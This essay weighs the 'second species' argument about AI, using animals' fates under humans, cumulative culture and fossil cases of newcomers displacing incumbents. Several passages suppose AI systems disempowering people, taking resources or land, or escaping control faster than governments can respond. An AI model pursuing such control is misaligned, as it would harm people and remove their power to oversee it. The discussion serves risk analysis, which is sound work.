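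People are large and breed slowly, which would make us vulnerable if AI systems hunted us, though they have no evident reason to. If machines instead took land, water or energy for other uses, our wide geographic range would matter more. We live in more places than any large wild mammal, which would protect us against losses in one region but not against a change to the whole atmosphere, such as the one in Russell's story about the oceans.

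Being useful to humans increased animals' numbers more than anything else, but it did not help the wild relatives of the animals people used. Farmed pigs together weigh as much as all sea mammals. In Indonesia, however, African swine fever has spread across the larger islands, and some wild pig populations have vanished. Three wild pig species there are now critically endangered, including the Sulawesi babirusa, which has long curving tusks.

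The horse is the best evidence of what happens to a useful animal when a substitute arrives. Suppose a horse does work worth $10 a day and costs $6 a day to keep, and then a tractor arrives that does the same work for $5. The horse ploughs as well as before, but no one will now pay more than $5 for a day of its ploughing, which is less than it costs to keep. Even an owner who likes horses has reason to stop breeding them. Economists often reply to fears about automation with the principle of *comparative advantage*, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle holds for horses too, since there was always some price at which they were worth hiring, but it didn't guarantee that this price would cover their keep.

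That makes usefulness poor long-term protection for people, even if Richards and colleagues are right that AI needs human labour for now. The protection could end even if the AI's goals stayed the same.

The comparison with horses is weak in one respect, because people own land and savings, and in many countries can vote to tax whoever owns the machines. Horses owned nothing and had a claim on food only through their work, so they lost it when their work was no longer needed. Whether we would end up like them therefore depends on whether property rights and votes are still respected once human work is no longer needed. That isn't safe to assume, because governments have always depended on people to pay taxes, serve in armies and keep the economy running.

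Animals could also do well by tolerating the landscapes that people made. Deer and boar outweigh rats, the most obvious example, in total mass. Their group of hoofed mammals makes up about half the biomass of wild land mammals, with white-tailed deer and wild boar among the largest contributors. Both eat crops and thrive at the edges of fields and suburbs. Pigs have also gone wild across much of the Americas, where they are not native.

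People could survive in a machine-run economy as rats do among humans only if it left behind something we could live on. Rats can live on human waste because they eat what we eat, but machines do not eat, and a data centre gives off mostly heat. There might still be plenty of cheap goods and unused land, particularly if the machines were mostly in deserts. Rats also breed faster than people can kill them, an advantage we do not have.

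A long shared history also helped, if Martin was right that the large animals of Africa and southern Asia had time to adapt to hunters. People can practise on weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrive, and they can learn within a lifetime what elephants needed many generations to evolve. But people have much less time, because AI systems may improve as much in a few years as hunters did in hundreds of thousands. Shared history may also have saved fewer species than it appears to, since the survivors would look well adapted even if the most vulnerable animals had died out earlier.

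Human concern saved the oryx and the mountain gorilla. Svenning and colleagues connect Europe's recoveries to growing tolerance of large animals, and note that such recoveries usually happen in high-income regions. Many people there no longer keep sheep or depend on a harvest that deer might eat, so they lose little by tolerating these animals. An AI with abundant resources might likewise lose little by leaving people plenty of room. But having little to lose isn't enough to save anyone. Rich Europeans could have gone without wolves just as easily, and they let the wolves return because enough of them cared.

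Concern for animals can also lead people to control or harm them. Europeans who welcomed the return of deer and wolves now argue about how many to shoot. After a video of a desert rain frog's squeaky call spread online, more people wanted one as a pet. The IUCN has since moved the species to a more threatened category, mostly because of diamond mining and energy projects but partly because of the pet trade.

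Gorillas and whales could not ask for better treatment and depended on people who spoke for them. We could make our own case to an AI, in detail and in its own language, an advantage no animal in the record had. This would help most with an AI that already cared somewhat about us but had misjudged what we wanted, and would hardly help with an indifferent one.

A newcomer that did not want meat, farmland, transport and company might have favoured quite different animals. The pattern that carries over best to AI is more general. How a species fared depended on what it had that people wanted, what it needed that people also needed, and how much people minded harming it.

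### Survival, control and suffering

An optimist can point out that after 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* most species still exist, and that over half of those on the Red List are listed as least concern. People could have killed the last sei whale, but they stopped hunting the species even though no whale could have forced them to. Concern for animals has also grown since governments paid hunters to exterminate wolves, and it grew fastest in some of the countries with the most power over nature. If intelligent beings tend to become kinder as they become richer, AI systems might do the same, and they might start out kinder than people did because they learn from people who already care about animals.

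This is a fair reading of the past sixty years in Europe, but it is less convincing for the world as a whole. When ornithologists reassessed 1,360 bird species, 61% had declining populations, compared with 44% in 2016. It is also unclear whether kindness followed from intelligence. People had the same brains when they wiped out the moa, but their wealth, knowledge and politics have changed since then. An AI might not respond to any of these as people did.

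A pessimist can accept every recovery and still reply that almost no large animal controls its own future. Mountain gorillas are increasing and dogs are thriving, but both depend on human decisions in which they have no part. On this view, the second species argument holds even without extinctions, because humans disempowered nearly every large land animal, including those whose numbers grew. The pessimist has to concede that these animals had less to lose than we do, since gorillas never made plans for their species and an aurochs exposed to drought and wolves didn't control its future either. Disempowerment would therefore be worse for people, who would notice what they had lost.

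Farming is the harder case for an optimist. The modern poultry industry did not exist when Butler took comfort from how kindly people treat their animals. A chicken raised for meat today grows so fast that its legs may fail to carry it, spends its life in a crowded shed and dies at about six weeks old. If a life like that is worse than no life, then raising more chickens makes the outcome worse, and the most successful species by weight has also had the worst welfare. Some farm animals live better, and a beef cow on good pasture may have a decent life until slaughter, but chickens far outnumber such animals.

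How bad the human record looks therefore depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | Result under humans |
|---|---|
| Red List species extinct, mostly since 1500 | About 0.5% |
| Megaherbivore species lost in the Late Quaternary | 81% |
| Living mammals of 10 kg or more now threatened | About 47% |
| Average change in monitored vertebrate populations, 1970–2022 | −73% |
| Weight of wild mammals since 1850 | −70% |
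| Weight of all mammals since before the megafauna extinctions | About fourfold increase |

These figures measure different things, so two people who quote different rows may not disagree. The first two rows are the most relevant to human extinction, but anyone who uses them has to explain why people are more like a sloth or more like the average snail. The falling weight of wild mammals is more informative about disempowerment, because it reflects how much of the world's land and food other animals still have to themselves.

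Freitas-Groff uses both kinds of measure in his estimates for AI. His estimates of the share of resources that a newly intelligent species eventually controls range from almost nothing to 100%, with a weighted average of 12%. He notes that AI control of resources could in principle be good for people, so he doesn't treat it as a catastrophe in itself. Neither measure covers how well the incumbents live. Dogs and chickens would score alike on both, since neither is extinct and people control the resources of both, but most people would much rather be kept the way dogs are than the way chickens are.

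## Whether intelligence or accumulated culture gave humans control

The second species argument starts from the premise that humans control the world because they are more intelligent than other animals. But AI Impacts points out that elephants do not rule moths, and Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees never ruled mice, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. It might still bring control above a level that only humans have reached.

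The rival explanation is that humans gained control through what they learned from each other, and that no individual human is clever enough to control very much. Carlsmith finds it plausible that a single human with no help or education would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

### What the explorers did not know

In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia. On the way back they and a companion, John King, ran out of food and became stranded at Cooper's Creek. The Yandruwandha people, who seemed to thrive there, gave them cakes made from a clover-like fern called nardoo, according to BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*. The men later made their own, but nardoo is poisonous unless prepared properly, and they had not learned how. Burke and Wills died in 1861, while King survived because the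 Yandruwandha took him in.

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, uses this case to question whether intelligence explains how humans came to live in so many habitats. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and a pressing reason to use it, but could not fish or hunt at the creek. Henrich also cites Sir John Franklin, who died with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped their ships in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit families fed themselves. He told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that humans owe their adaptability to learning from others, "not to our raw brainpower".

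Neither expedition was a clean test, because Burke's was poorly led and badly planned, and 129 sailors needed far more food than an Inuit camp did. Still, a few months of hard thinking did not replace what their neighbours had learned over many generations.

Intelligence can even lead people to abandon a useful practice. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts too small to taste can still cause serious long-term harm. A clever cook who skipped a step would notice no difference at dinner and might conclude that the step was pointless, so she would be safer copying her mother exactly.

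Recipes like this belong to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. A simple model shows how much depends on passing them on. Suppose that each generation forgets a fraction *l* of what the previous one knew and invents an amount *a* of its own. The stock of knowledge *K* then changes like this:

*K*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *l*)*K*ₜ + *a*

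The stock of knowledge stops growing when losses equal inventions, at *K* = *a*/*l*, where *a* is the rate of invention and *l* is the share of knowledge lost. If *a* is 1, the limit is 2 for a species that forgets half of what it knows, 10 for one that forgets a tenth, and 100 for one that forgets a hundredth. Raising the share that survives from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit tenfold, while making everyone 10% more inventive raises it by only 10%. A fairly small improvement in learning from others could have greatly increased what humans knew.

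### Apes and small children

If humans are simply more intelligent than apes, small children should beat apes at every kind of task. If humans instead specialise in learning from others, children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half.

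All of them did the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward after it moved and picking the larger of two quantities. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
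| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities. The children were far better in all three areas of social skill: communication, learning from a demonstration, and understanding what others see or intend.

This is what the cultural account predicts, but the comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children in the social tasks. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, while the children still had most of their mental growth ahead of them, so the equal scores on physical tasks do not mean that adults of the two species reason equally well about objects.

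The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys can match apes on these tasks, a tie between chimpanzees and children is less striking.

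Chimpanzees also have some social skills that researchers once thought were uniquely human. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, they can anticipate that someone will look for an object where he wrongly believes it is. The human advantage in social learning may therefore be one of degree. But in the model, a difference of degree is enough to produce a very large difference in accumulated knowledge.

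### Nearly 300,000 years without farming

*Homo sapiens* has existed for more than 300,000 years but has farmed for only about 12,000, or 4% of that time. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) presumes that early humans could have learned modern language, science and mathematics if anyone had been there to teach them. If he is right, the great increase in power from early humans to today's came with hardly any change in their capacity to learn, so a capable brain was not enough to give humans control.

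The delay looks shorter if the extinction of the megafauna counts as a global effect, since people with stone tools may have destroyed many of those animals long before anyone farmed. Part of the delay may also have been a wait for some genetic change. We can't test what early humans were able to learn, and skulls show the size and shape of a brain but little about its abilities. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* puts the likely beginning of the capacity for complex culture at about 250,000 years ago, and a genetic change at that time would explain only a small part of the delay.

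A late genetic change is unlikely to have triggered farming in particular, because people in at least eleven regions started farming independently. The ancestors of many of them had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. *Trust and Cooperation* treats the rapid changes of the last 10,000 years as a sign of cultural evolution, which can work faster than genetic evolution.

Slow accumulation cannot fully explain the delay either. In the model, people who forget 1% per generation get nearly two thirds of the way to their ceiling in 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Something must have kept the ceiling low or repeatedly destroyed what people had learned. The climate could have done this. It was unstable during the ice ages and has been fairly stable since, and knowledge of local plants is less useful if the plants keep changing.

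The way people lived may also have mattered. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that human culture developed in steps as foragers came to live with unrelated people, divide their work and move often between camps. Ideas could then spread well beyond one family. A small, isolated group would have had fewer inventors and lost more of what they invented.

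If people began farming only once the climate was stable or their network of neighbours was large enough, their brains were capable of farming long before then. Neither explanation therefore attributes the start of farming to individual intelligence. The cultural account is not settled, however. *Through Time and Across Traits* lists it alongside several others, including the hypotheses that hunters became cleverer and more cooperative as their prey got smaller, and that human minds evolved to form alliances and deceive rivals.

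### What AI systems would start with

Culture requires brains that can learn from others. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people, but they still scored only about half as well as the children on the social tasks. The abilities to learn from others and to solve problems alone may also evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species under similar zoo conditions and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were also better at solving problems. Intelligence and culture are therefore partly intertwined as explanations. In the model, knowledge depends on both invention and memory, and a species that is very bad at either one accumulates almost no knowledge.

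If the cultural account is right, the second species argument needs a different premise about where human control came from, but AI may fit the new premise better than the old one. A child needs about twenty years to learn a small part of what earlier generations knew. A language model learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its developers can copy the trained model exactly. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems can share information more easily than brains can, and that they could form groups and create their own technology. In terms of the model, *l* is close to zero, so the ceiling on knowledge is extremely high. A million copies could all add to the same stock of knowledge, although they may all have the same ideas.

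Text leaves out much of what people know through skill and habit. Human power also rests on farms, power stations and armies, which an AI does not acquire by reading about them. To control these, it would need people to hand them over or lose them. People can also become more capable by learning from what AI systems discover, as long as the knowledge is shared and they can understand and use it, whereas gorillas could learn almost nothing from human science.

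Vinding draws a more hopeful conclusion from the cultural account. He calls language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences, which nobody can repeat. Physics already predicts the motion of the planets so accurately that even a much better mind could improve the predictions only slightly. He therefore expects people to understand future AI far better than chimpanzees understand people. Robin Hanson, whom he quotes, argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all.

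Those particular steps cannot happen twice, but there may be others. The exact copying of a trained mind is something humans have never had, so it is arguably a zero-to-one step too. Understanding an opponent is also not enough to beat it. Vinding discusses chess ratings, which predict the average score of a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher:

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The highest chess rating any human has reached is 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3,600 for the best possible machine. He considers this gap small because a beginner is about 2,500 points below the best human. But under the Elo formula, a human rated 718 points below the machine would average only 1.6 points from 100 games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, despite knowing the rules perfectly and being able to follow every move.

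### From chimpanzees to the speed of AI

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yudkowsky infers from this that AI capabilities could jump suddenly. He reasons that natural selection had been improving brains for hundreds of millions of years when a fairly small further change produced a species vastly more successful than its relatives. An AI might likewise improve for years with modest effects, then become far more powerful after one more improvement.

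Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that evolution did not select for the kind of intelligence that gave humans control until late. If selection began to favour it only recently, we should expect a rapid rise from a low starting point, which need not have involved a sudden leap. AI developers always want useful systems, so he expects them to pursue such gains all along.

How sudden a change looks depends on what one measures. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) date from around 1960, and their efficiency improved drastically in the 1990s. A chart of LEDs alone shows a sudden leap, but a chart of the best lighting available at each date looks much smoother, because other lamps had also been improving. Similarly, the rise of human power looks more sudden when compared with the whole history of brains than with the period in which selection favoured the traits that made humans powerful.

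Cumulative culture can support either side of this dispute. Vinding argues that the leap took place across whole societies over thousands of years, so improving one machine's "brain" would be unlikely to make it dominant by itself. But the same history could be an example of an *overhang*, in which an ability builds up but can't be used until a missing ingredient arrives. People may have had brains capable of farming long before they farmed. Developers could spend years making AI systems better at separate tasks, then find a good way for the systems to learn from each other. The dispute is therefore partly about how long competing companies could overlook such a valuable improvement.

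Vinding also cites chess as evidence that progress through the human range can be slow. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, and by the end they had about a million times more computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that the gap between weak human players and the best is small, but we can't reliably use it to predict how many years another ability will take, because that depends on how fast computing power and methods improve.

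Speed matters to incumbents because they need time to react. Christiano defines a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow transition would be much faster than ordinary growth.

Steady progress makes it easier to see what is coming, but it does not guarantee enough time to respond. Suppose that AI systems become uncontrollable three years after their first alarming incident, and that governments need five years to agree on a rule and enforce it. The rule would come too late whether progress over those three years was steady or included a sudden jump. Similarly, the settlers who wiped out New Zealand's moa did so without any sudden improvement in their abilities.

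AI could also advance faster than humans did without a sudden jump in ability. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while Carlsmith cites about two billion cycles a second for modern computers, roughly ten million times faster. One cycle accomplishes far less than one thought, so an AI would not think ten million times faster than a person. But human culture accumulated over generations that each took decades to grow up, whereas copies of an AI can start work at once.

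### More than one scale

Anyone who predicts a jump in intelligence assumes that there is a scale for measuring it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of intelligence rising exponentially makes no sense unless all the minds on it can be put in a single order. Herrmann and colleagues' scores show the difficulty, because the gap between children and chimpanzees depends on how the tasks are weighted, and none of the resulting figures is the true distance between the two species. The children and chimpanzees were level on physical tasks, but the children led by about 40 percentage points on social tasks, and by about 20 if both kinds of task count equally.

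The lack of a single scale does not make incumbents any safer. An AI could become extremely good at learning from others, keeping what it learns and working in large groups while still failing at things any child can do. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

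## How often newcomers displaced incumbents earlier in the history of life

Besides humans, many new groups of animals and microbes have appeared where others were already established, and fossils sometimes record what happened next. None of these newcomers had general intelligence, but they are still useful for checking how often a newcomer's rise coincided with an incumbent's fall, and how often one caused the other.

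### Displacement, vacancy and coexistence

Suppose a new café opens on a street and some years later the old one is gone. The new café may have taken its customers, or the old owner may have retired and the new café grew because the street had no other. A visitor who saw the street only at the beginning and the end could not tell which happened. The two cafés could also have both stayed open, or merged.

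Palaeontologists have the same difficulty. *Competitive displacement* is the decline of an incumbent caused by a newcomer that uses the same resources better. In many apparent cases, the incumbent had already declined for another reason and the newcomer filled the space it left. Only real displacement is evidence that the incumbent would have been safe without the newcomer.

### How fossils can reveal competition

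The simplest test is to count the genera in each group over time and plot the two curves. If the incumbent shrinks gradually while the newcomer grows, the curves form a "double wedge", which suggests competition. If the incumbent collapses suddenly and the newcomer expands only afterwards, a catastrophe is the more likely cause. A slow change in climate could also produce a double wedge by harming one group and helping the other. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* points out that such curves are not enough to show competition without evidence that the animals used similar resources.

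A mathematical model makes the idea of competition easier to test. The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski used a model of this kind for two groups of shellfish, the brachiopods and the bivalves:

d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − (*B* + *aC*)/*K*)

*B* is the number of brachiopod genera, *C* is the number of bivalve genera, and *K* is the number of brachiopod genera the sea floor could hold if there were no bivalves. *r* is how fast brachiopods diversify when they have plenty of room, and *a* is how much room each bivalve genus takes up relative to a brachiopod genus. If *K* is 1,000, *a* is 1 and there are 600 brachiopod genera, their number grows while there are fewer than 400 bivalve genera and falls when there are more.

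More recent models separate two ways in which a group can shrink. Its members may die out faster, or new ones may form more slowly. A simple version for the extinction rate *μ* is:

*μ* = *μ*₀e^(*gD*)

Here *μ*₀ is the rate without rivals, *D* is the number of rival species and *g* is the strength of their effect. If *g* is 0.02, the arrival of 35 rivals doubles the rate. Researchers estimate *g* from the fossils, along with similar terms for temperature and other influences, and allow for gaps in the fossil record.

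Another test is whether changes in one group help predict later changes in the other, as they should if the first is driving the second down. In *When fossil clades 'compete'*, Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021) applied this test to bryozoans, tiny animals whose colonies form crusts on rocks and shells. When colonies of the two main groups meet, the cheilostomes usually grow over the cyclostomes. Fossils very rarely preserve direct evidence of this kind of contest.

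Lidgard and colleagues compiled 40,190 fossil occurrences from the past 150 million years. Cheilostomes began to outnumber cyclostomes at the average site about 85 to 75 million years ago, and worldwide at about the same time or a little later. The rate at which new cheilostomes appeared had no detectable link with the rates at which cyclostomes appeared or died out. The best-supported link was between the two groups' extinction rates, each of which seemed to affect the other. When cheilostomes died out faster, cyclostomes tended to as well. If cheilostomes had been suppressing cyclostomes, cyclostomes should have done better at those times. Cyclostomes never went into a sustained worldwide decline, even though they lost most of these local contests. The researchers did not have enough records of overgrowth to test its effect directly, so they could have missed a weak effect.

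### Clams and brachiopods

Bivalves, such as clams, mussels and oysters, are far more diverse today than brachiopods, which also have two shells and live in much the same way. Brachiopods were a major part of life on the sea floor until about 252 million years ago. Many biologists thought bivalves had won because they were better adapted, until Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway challenged the idea in 1980. They called the two groups "ships that pass in the night" and argued that both had followed similar paths until a mass extinction reset their numbers.

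That extinction killed about 80% to 90% of marine animal species, according to Raia and colleagues. Huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia caused it, with no newcomer involved. The eruptions released greenhouse gases, temperatures rose by more than 10°C, and the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen.

In 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues found evidence against the view that bivalves and brachiopods had little effect on each other. In their analysis, the rate at which bivalves died out helped to predict how fast new brachiopods appeared, as we would expect if bivalves had been holding brachiopods back.

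Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, reexamined the question using about 332,000 fossil occurrences and checked the names and dates from the critical period more closely. They found neither the decline of brachiopods well before the mass extinction nor the slowing of bivalve diversification towards the present that Sepkoski's model requires. During the extinction, brachiopods died out almost twice as fast as bivalves, and several brachiopod orders disappeared. The orders that survived or arose later did not go into a long decline, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic they were as diverse as brachiopods had been before the extinction.

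Recovery from mass extinctions can explain an initial sign of competition in their model, which was that fewer new brachiopods appeared when there were more bivalves. Fewer new bivalves appeared then too. After a mass extinction there are few genera of either kind and both diversify quickly, which produces this pattern without any competition. The effect disappeared in periods with no mass extinction. Guo and colleagues raise a similar objection to the 2015 result. Brachiopod extinctions also predicted the appearance of new brachiopods, so disasters that struck both groups could explain the link.

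Bivalves probably coped better with heat than brachiopods did. They recovered immediately after the extinction, while brachiopods took about two million years longer and diversified mainly once the sea had cooled. This advantage did not depend on bivalves taking anything from brachiopods.

The dispute continues. The bryozoan study, which Liow worked on, still maintains that bivalves and brachiopods affected each other. Guo and colleagues accept that the two can compete locally, since more brachiopods died in cage experiments when mussels were present, especially without predators. They explain the great collapse well, but not why bivalves diversified so much from the Cretaceous onwards while brachiopods did not. They also had no continuous records of the sea's oxygen or acidity to include.

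### North American dogs

The best evidence for competitive displacement comes from the dog family. Dogs first appeared in North America about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies, only one of which survives. *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues, 2015) tested whether body size, climate or competition explained the loss of the other two. *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages* (Alisson, 2015) reports that the study used about 1,500 fossils of 120 dog species and 744 fossils of 115 species from five other carnivore families, including cats and bears.

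Competition explained the losses better than climate or body size did. As rival carnivores became more diverse, the two extinct subfamilies lost species faster and formed fewer new ones. The older subfamily faced competition from the other, the "bone-crushing" dogs, which had grown larger and so more like it. Cats then arrived from Eurasia, and as they diversified, the bone-crushers, with 30 to 40 species, declined and were extinct by about 4 million years ago. According to National Geographic, the bone-crushers may have been generalists caught between cats that ambushed their prey and dogs that chased it. The surviving subfamily also lost species, but new ones replaced them, and cats had no apparent effect on it.

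Sources disagree about when cats arrived, which weakens the case for displacement. Alisson puts their arrival at about 20 million years ago, but *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* puts it at about 10 million years ago. If the later date is right, cats arrived too late to have started the older subfamily's decline, though they could still have helped drive the bone-crushers extinct. With either date, the displacement would have taken at least six million years. Silvestro and colleagues themselves note that researchers generally consider competition between whole groups to be rare.

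### The meeting of the American faunas

For most of the past 66 million years, South America was an island continent with its own mammals. Then the land that is now Panama joined it to North America. The connection is usually dated to about 3 million years ago, although *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* notes that some animals crossed before it was complete. Today 45% of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while 10% of North America's, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones.

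The traditional explanation is that northern mammals were better competitors. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 19,878 fossil occurrences, 3,019 of them from South America. It left out roughly the last 126,000 years so that the megafauna extinctions could not affect the result. If northern mammals were simply better invaders, they should have crossed more often or diversified more after arriving, but they did neither. In the main period of exchange, the crossing rate was 0.65 per genus per million years going south and 0.60 going north, too close to tell apart.

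The difference was that native mammals died out faster in South America than in North America. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, the extinction rate for native genera was 0.32 per million years in South America and 0.18 in North America. At those rates, about 58% of the southern genera alive at the start would disappear over the period, compared with 38% of the northern ones. South America then had fewer kinds of mammal left that could spread north.

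The immigrants could still have caused the extinctions. South America's native hoofed animals had never lived with northern carnivores and may have been easy prey, while immigrants such as deer had evolved alongside those carnivores. In the period that followed, both carnivores and even-toed hoofed animals had more immigrant genera in South America than random crossing would predict.

But the timing is evidence against the immigrants being the main cause. The southern extinction rate peaked before most of them arrived. A large share of the losses in Argentina came about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite impact, when the climate was becoming cooler and drier. South America's own large predators, relatives of the marsupials, died out between 4.5 and 3.3 million years ago. Carrillo and colleagues cite analyses that found these predators overlapped too little with the northern carnivores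 for competition to explain this, and *No evidence for niche competition* reaches a similar conclusion about the sabre-toothed members of the group. The northern carnivores then diversified into the niches these predators had left. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the story of "less competitive" southern mammals was oversimplified, and in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* calls the reason they disappeared an open question.

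### The advantage of being there first

Newcomers may also fail because other organisms already occupy the space. *Incumbents' advantage* is an established group's tendency to keep out newcomers that would do as well or better in its place. For example, an oak sapling gets little light under a full-grown beech, even if it would grow well in the beech's place.

Numbers are part of the reason. Suppose that a habitat has room for *N* animals, and that each newcomer leaves *r* times as many young as an incumbent does. In a standard model, where a newborn takes the place of a random animal that dies, the chance that *i* newcomers eventually take over the whole habitat is:

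(1 − *r*^−*i*)/(1 − *r*^−*N*)

If a habitat has room for 1,000 animals and newcomers breed 10% better than incumbents, a single newcomer's line has about a 9% chance of replacing the incumbents. It usually dies out early through bad luck. Twenty newcomers arriving together have an 85% chance, and fifty have a 99% chance.

A mass extinction removes the incumbents' advantage because it empties the habitat. Some researchers argue that bivalves succeeded this way, by moving into places the dead brachiopods had left and then, as the new incumbents, keeping the remaining brachiopods out. Guo and colleagues accept that bivalves spread quickly, but they do not accept that bivalves kept brachiopods out, because brachiopods diversified again a few million years later.

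People have a strong incumbents' advantage over AI because they own the land, the power stations and the companies. But their advantage in numbers would not last long, because developers can copy an AI system at will, so a run of bad luck would not wipe it out. Companies also pay to bring AI systems into their offices and factories, whereas the incumbent brachiopods never helped clams to settle.

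### Poisoned air, island predators and merged cells

Some newcomers harmed incumbents without competing with them for resources. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that made oxygen as a waste product began to change the atmosphere, and oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes that had evolved without it. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few identifiable fossils. Others survived in places that oxygen does not reach, such as deep mud, and their relatives live there and in animal guts today. This is the closest natural parallel to the ruined atmosphere in Russell's story about the oceans. However, the change in the atmosphere took an extremely long time, many organisms adapted to it, and animals like us now depend on the oxygen.

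Predators that people carry to islands eliminate native species much faster. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and within about forty years it had eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. As the birds became rare, the snakes survived by eating lizards, which remained common, just as hunters could live on deer while the mammoths disappeared. Greater intelligence is unlikely to explain the snake's success against the birds.

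Sometimes the newcomer and the incumbent become one organism. Almost all human cells contain mitochondria, small structures that supply most of the cell's energy. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. Most of the bacterium's genes have since disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria keep only 37. Mitochondria are now extremely numerous, but they can no longer live on their own.

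In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the possibility that humans and AI could come to form a single evolutionary unit. The example of mitochondria suggests that such a merger would be safe only if the AI's survival depended on that of humans. Mitochondria pass from mother to child, so a mitochondrion that kills its host before she reproduces leaves no descendants either. Even this dependence does not remove every conflict. In many plants mitochondria pass only through the seeds, so pollen is of no use to them, and some carry genes that stop the plant from making it.

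Mitochondria stay cooperative because they reproduce together with their host cells. People and AI systems would lack this link, since a company can copy a system whether or not its users have children. The company's need for customers might partly replace it, but only while that need lasted. A successful merger could also leave one partner with no independence, as it did the mitochondria.

### How the choice of cases sets the rate

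| Case | What happened to the incumbents | Best-supported mechanism | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brachiopods and bivalves | Lost several orders, but survive | Mass extinction, then hot seas | Sudden collapse, with the gap widening over 100 million years |
| Cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans | Outnumbered, with no sustained decline | Local competition, with little clear global effect | Tens of millions of years |
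| North American dogs | Two of three subfamilies died out | Competition with other dogs and cats | Millions of years |
| South American mammals | Native genera fell by 52% | Higher extinction, cause disputed | Millions of years |
| Microbes harmed by oxygen | Unknown losses, with survivors in oxygen-free places | Changed environment | Probably hundreds of millions of years |
| Guam's forest birds | Most species gone | Predation | About 40 years |
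| Mitochondria and their host cell | Both survive as one organism | Merger | Unknown |

Fossil studies tested four of these pairs for competition, and the evidence for it is good only for the dogs. This rate of one in four is not a reliable base rate. Researchers studied these groups because one seemed to have replaced the other, so the sample leaves out newcomers that changed little.

Counting every arrival gives a much lower figure. According to an old rule of thumb in ecology, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, so about 1% of introduced species become pests. The rule fits some groups poorly, and introduced birds and mammals succeed much more often. Counting only predators that reached islands with no native predators would give a figure many times higher. Freitas-Groff's pooled estimate includes the effect of invasive mammals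 on island birds, but none of the slow replacements in the fossil record.

The unit of time matters even more. Extinction rates in the two Americas differed by 0.14 per million years. Even if northern immigrants such as deer and cats caused all of that difference, which the evidence on timing is against, the extra risk to a genus over fifty years would be 0.0007%. Applying that figure to AI assumes that AI would change the world no faster than those animals did.

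Earlier displacements are almost no guide to how quickly an intelligent newcomer could displace its rivals, or to whether incumbents could resist it, because the earlier newcomers lacked human-level intelligence. Cats, for example, could improve as hunters only as fast as mutation and selection allowed, and their rivals could adapt at a similar pace. Cats could not plan, work out why an attempt had failed or copy a better method from another continent. Humans can do all three within one lifetime, which is one reason their effects took thousands of years instead of millions.

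These cases are better evidence about how newcomers displace incumbents. Newcomers that competed for the same resources displaced their rivals slowly and often incompletely. The fastest losses came from a snake that ate the incumbents, and some of the most far-reaching changes came from bacteria that added oxygen to the air. Neither the snake nor the bacteria needed intelligence to have these effects. An AI that only did people's jobs better than they do would resemble the competitors, such as the bivalves or the cats. An AI whose industry changed the atmosphere or took over most farmland would be more like the bacteria, though it might act as fast as the snake.

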